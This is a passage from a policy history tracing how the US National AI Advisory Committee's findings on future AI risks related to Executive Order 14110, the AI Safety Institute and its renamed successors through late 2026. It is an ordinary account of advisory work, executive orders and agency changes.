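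The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, pressed the committee in the opposite direction. Its comment of October 18, 2023, is the only written comment NIST lists for the next day's meeting. The group saw a significant chance that AI would seriously threaten national security within 3 to 10 years, either because people used it as a weapon or because it pursued goals its designers never intended.

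The argument rested mainly on trends. The computation used to train advanced systems had been growing about 4.2-fold a year, or roughly 300-fold in four years. AI was also beginning to automate parts of AI research, and better AI would attract more investment. The group thought these effects could reinforce each other until capabilities increased sharply within months, so a government that waited for clear evidence would have little time to respond.

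It therefore called for a federal office that would license frontier models before companies developed or released them, and that could pause dangerous projects in a national security emergency. It proposed a registry of advanced AI chips as a first step toward controlling the hardware. It also called for countries to agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until they had adequate safety techniques, and supported export controls against countries that refused.

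The early end of the group's forecast passed in October 2026. The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks that autumn partly fits the warning, though the methods were not new. The group had admitted that such forecasts are difficult and that earlier ones had erred in both directions. It concluded only that nobody should be highly confident that smarter-than-human AI is far away. That is close to the committee's view that experts disagree about timing, but the group used it to support much more specific demands.

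The Center for AI Policy and the members who wanted a rights-based approach worried about different harms, but both wanted binding rules. The members thought Congress had to legislate because executive orders and agency action were not enough. The Center for AI Policy thought voluntary standards would fail because companies profit from building larger systems even when the risks are severe.

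## How the findings relate to Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

On October 30, 2023, eleven days after NAIAC's October meeting, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI and required companies to report on their largest models. Two days later, at a summit in Britain, the administration announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body at NIST for testing and measuring AI. There is little evidence that the Findings helped to bring about either one, despite the close timing.

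### Timing and credit

The Findings had only eleven days to affect an order that fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. The White House said in July 2023, when it announced the companies' voluntary commitments, that it was already developing an executive order, so work on the order began before Bengio, Rossi and Russell spoke to the committee on August 3. The Findings probably did not appear online until after Biden had signed the order.

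The dates do not rule out informal influence. The committee's job was to advise the White House, officials could watch the August session, and members could have shared drafts or talked to the people writing the order. No public record shows that this happened.

In a November 2023 statement supporting the order, NAIAC wrote that it was "particularly enthusiastic" about the adoption of major recommendations from its first-year report. Its examples included chief AI officers at federal agencies, a White House AI Council, wide use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing power and data. The statement did not mention the Findings. Since an advisory committee has good reason to claim whatever influence it can, the omission suggests that the Findings had little influence on the order.

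Six months later, the committee's *Year-Two Insights Report* also left out the Findings. It matched nine pieces of NAIAC's guidance, all from the first-year report, with actions by the administration. It did credit a submission by four members, writing as individuals, who wanted policy to rest on civil and human rights, and matched it with the order's passages on civil rights and workers. In a short summary of its impact, NAIAC (2024) listed eight measures from the order and again left out the Findings.

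Some of the matches the committee claimed are loose. It had recommended that at least three agencies try out the Risk Management Framework, while Biden told a range of agencies to adopt it. It had wanted a council for emerging technology in general, and Biden created one for AI. For the research resource, the order credits a separate task force whose plan the committee had endorsed, so the order and the committee may agree because both followed that plan.

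### The two texts compared

The same caution applies to the overlap between the Findings and *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The two documents share most of their main subjects but differ greatly in detail.

| Subject | The Findings | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Outside verification, registration and licensing as "other possible suggestions" for certain systems | Companies must report training plans, security measures and safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
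| Biological risk | Bioweapons among the catastrophic risks, with no specific remedy | Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders; a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Synthetic content | A warning about deepfakes; users should know when they are dealing with an AI | A Commerce Department study of labeling, watermarking and detection, then guidance for agencies |
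| Workers | Retraining; a warning that inequality could rise if nobody detects disruption early | Studies of AI's effects on jobs and of support for displaced workers; principles for employers |
| International work | Cooperation with nations beyond the traditional allies to prevent misuse | Efforts to build an international framework and win partners' support for voluntary commitments |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, so the threshold measures the computation used to train a model. Both thresholds were provisional, and the Commerce Department could replace them.

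These subjects were common in AI policy in 2023. The voluntary commitments of July had already covered security testing, biological risk and watermarking, and both the White House and the committee knew them well. An unusual idea in both texts would be better evidence of influence, but the order includes none of the committee's more distinctive ideas, such as kill switches and wage insurance. The Findings also lack the order's most distinctive provisions, the computing thresholds and the screening of DNA orders.

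The order's reporting threshold is closer to Bengio's Senate testimony than to the Findings, because the committee had dropped his computing threshold for registration. The idea therefore did not reach the order's drafters through the Findings, and it may not have come from Bengio either, since other researchers were proposing similar thresholds that year.

The order's treatment of workers is closer to the members' rights-based submission than to the committee's discussion of jobs, which was mostly about displacement and inequality. Biden wrote that employers should not use AI in ways that undermine rights, worsen job quality or encourage "undue worker surveillance". The members had also raised monitoring at work.

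Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about their largest models, but they did not need its permission to build or release them. If a company's tests revealed a serious danger, it had to report the results, but the reporting rule gave the department no power to block the release. The rule was close to the registration that the committee had mentioned, but further from third-party verification, because companies reported on their own tests. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. A general licensing system would almost certainly have required Congress to pass a new law.

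The reporting rule also did little about the ordinary systems that NAIAC had worried about that same month, because its threshold of 10²⁶ operations was probably more than had been used to train any model then on the market. Other parts of the order, including those on the government's own use of AI, applied to less capable systems.

### The rapid response team

In October 2023, NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* proposed an AI Lead Rapid Response Team, a new institution distinct from the AISI. The team would record weaknesses in AI systems, test models, recommend fixes and catalog incidents, such as a circulating deepfake or a system that leaked its users' information. It would also help the government respond to chemical and biological threats.

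The committee's model was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, established in the 1980s as cybersecurity threats emerged. DARPA put CERT inside the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center. Outside organizations such as universities run these centers, which do long-term work for the government. According to the committee, CERT had its first capabilities within several months.

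NAIAC wanted to use an existing center to gain the same speed. The Commerce Department would lead a group of sponsoring agencies, possibly including the Defense and Energy departments. The committee also thought a research center could give companies a trusted place to share confidential information and combine open and classified work.

This is the clearest link with the Findings, in which the committee called for both open and classified research without saying who should do it. The rapid response team would have been one group that could do this research.

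Unlike the team, the AISI belonged to a standards agency. It concentrated on tests, benchmarks and guidance, while the team would have dealt with incidents as they happened. Some tasks overlapped, such as testing models and working with companies on common standards. But the AISI did not fill the gap the committee had identified, and in November the committee recommended a pilot system for reporting harm from AI.

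### Money and scope for the AISI

NIST (2023) described the AISI and its consortium of outside partners as part of its response to the order, which had given NIST work on evaluating AI capabilities, authenticating content and creating test environments. NIST's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), based the consortium's work on the order and on NIST's roadmap for the Risk Management Framework. Neither founding document mentions NAIAC.

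NAIAC tried to influence what the institute became. In its December 2023 *Recommendation* (2023) on implementing the AISI, the committee asked for "hard funding" to pay for full-time researchers, computing resources and support staff. It wanted the institute to lead the most important research itself, because it thought sensitive or critical work should not depend on the consortium's volunteer members alone. The need was urgent because the order set short deadlines and other agencies were waiting for the institute's methods.

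The committee noted that Britain had announced an "initial investment" of £100 million in its own safety institute. The committee did not request a specific sum for the AISI, but the American bodies it offered as models had annual budgets of around $100 million or more. The British figure is not directly comparable because it was not an annual budget.

The footnotes cite the committee's first-year report and a different set of findings, on how AI affects marginalized communities, but not the Findings on future risks. The committee's suggestions for the institute included testing methods, standards for authenticating content, an auditing framework and an observatory to track advances in AI. The committee did not mention bioweapons or loss of control in these suggestions, even though it had listed catastrophic risks two months earlier.

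NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* marked the recommendation as implemented by the White House. The institute was created, but the administration had announced it a month before the committee made the recommendation. The request for money was less successful. In November 2026 the institute's successor was receiving $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

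The committee next advised the AISI on the institute's scope. In March 2024 NAIAC held panels with 15 experts, none of whom had spoken at the August 2023 session on future risks. A different working group, on safety, trust and rights, then drew on those panels to prepare NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* of May 2024. The committee defined AI safety as "expansive", covering weak and powerful systems, near-term and long-term risks, and both known harms such as discrimination and possible chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear catastrophes.

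The committee reasoned that safety depends on how people use a system as well as on the system itself. A self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin has made a technical error, but a language model that writes a convincing phishing email may have made none. Tests of the model alone can miss harms like phishing, yet the committee cited research showing that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested only what systems could do.

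The committee therefore asked the AISI to develop rigorous evaluation standards for the whole range of risks, including AI's effects on society. It warned against focusing on any one kind of risk at the expense of others. This was more balanced than its October statement on existential risk, which had warned only against neglecting existing risks and opportunities. The committee also asked the government for substantial research funding.

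In the May document, the committee described the evidence for potentially catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", a judgment it had avoided in the Findings. It cited two of the experts, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Bengio and Russell would probably have objected, and the choice of experts may partly explain why the two documents differ. The committee also noted that safety made up only about 2% of AI research, so the lack of evidence partly reflected a lack of study. None of the document's 35 footnotes cites the Findings.

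### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This ended the requirement that companies report on their largest models. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing officials to design a voluntary framework instead. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to their most advanced models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials could learn more from access to a model than from a company's own test report, but developers can refuse to take part.

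The AISI continued with a narrower mission. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that the government had used national security as a pretext for regulation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium also dropped "Safety" from its name in 2026.

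NIST's March 2026 presentation, *Artificial Intelligence Update*, lists capability evaluations and national security evaluations among CAISI's work. The capability evaluations measure general abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The security evaluations test for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that people could use for good or harm, so they address some of the catastrophic risks in Finding 3. Neither measures discrimination or effects on society, which in 2024 NAIAC wanted the institute to evaluate.

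By late October 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes Trump's preferred term for AI, and it had no permanent leader. According to the Associated Press story, the administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

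The center's independence is also in doubt. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the center's results, while others think the move could bring it more prominence and money. In 2023, NAIAC valued the institute's place in a "neutral, independent federal agency".

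The center still produces some public work. In October, Scale AI released a test it had developed with CAISSI, containing 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran the test on about 30 leading models. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a potentially harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

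In November the center asked for comments on draft guidance, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI's help than without it. The draft covers evaluation methods, so it does not replace the missing reports on particular systems.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

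The companies' safety promises also remain voluntary. In Finding 4, the committee suggested making some of their 2023 commitments mandatory, but in September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact. In early November, the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

NAIAC has almost disappeared from public view. On January 28, 2025, eight days after the revocation of Executive Order 14110, it approved a draft report for the new administration with ten priority areas for AI policy. Competitiveness and innovation came first among the report's broader themes, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The terms of 23 members were due to end that April, including everyone on the AI Futures working group's January 2025 roster. Only four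 people on the committee's last published list had terms ending later, in September 2027.

Because Congress created the committee by statute, revoking Biden's order did not abolish it. NIST called for nominations in April 2025 and still accepts them. But the committee's official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no scheduled meetings as of its July 2026 update. The page also does not list the committee's members, and membership questions must be sent by email.
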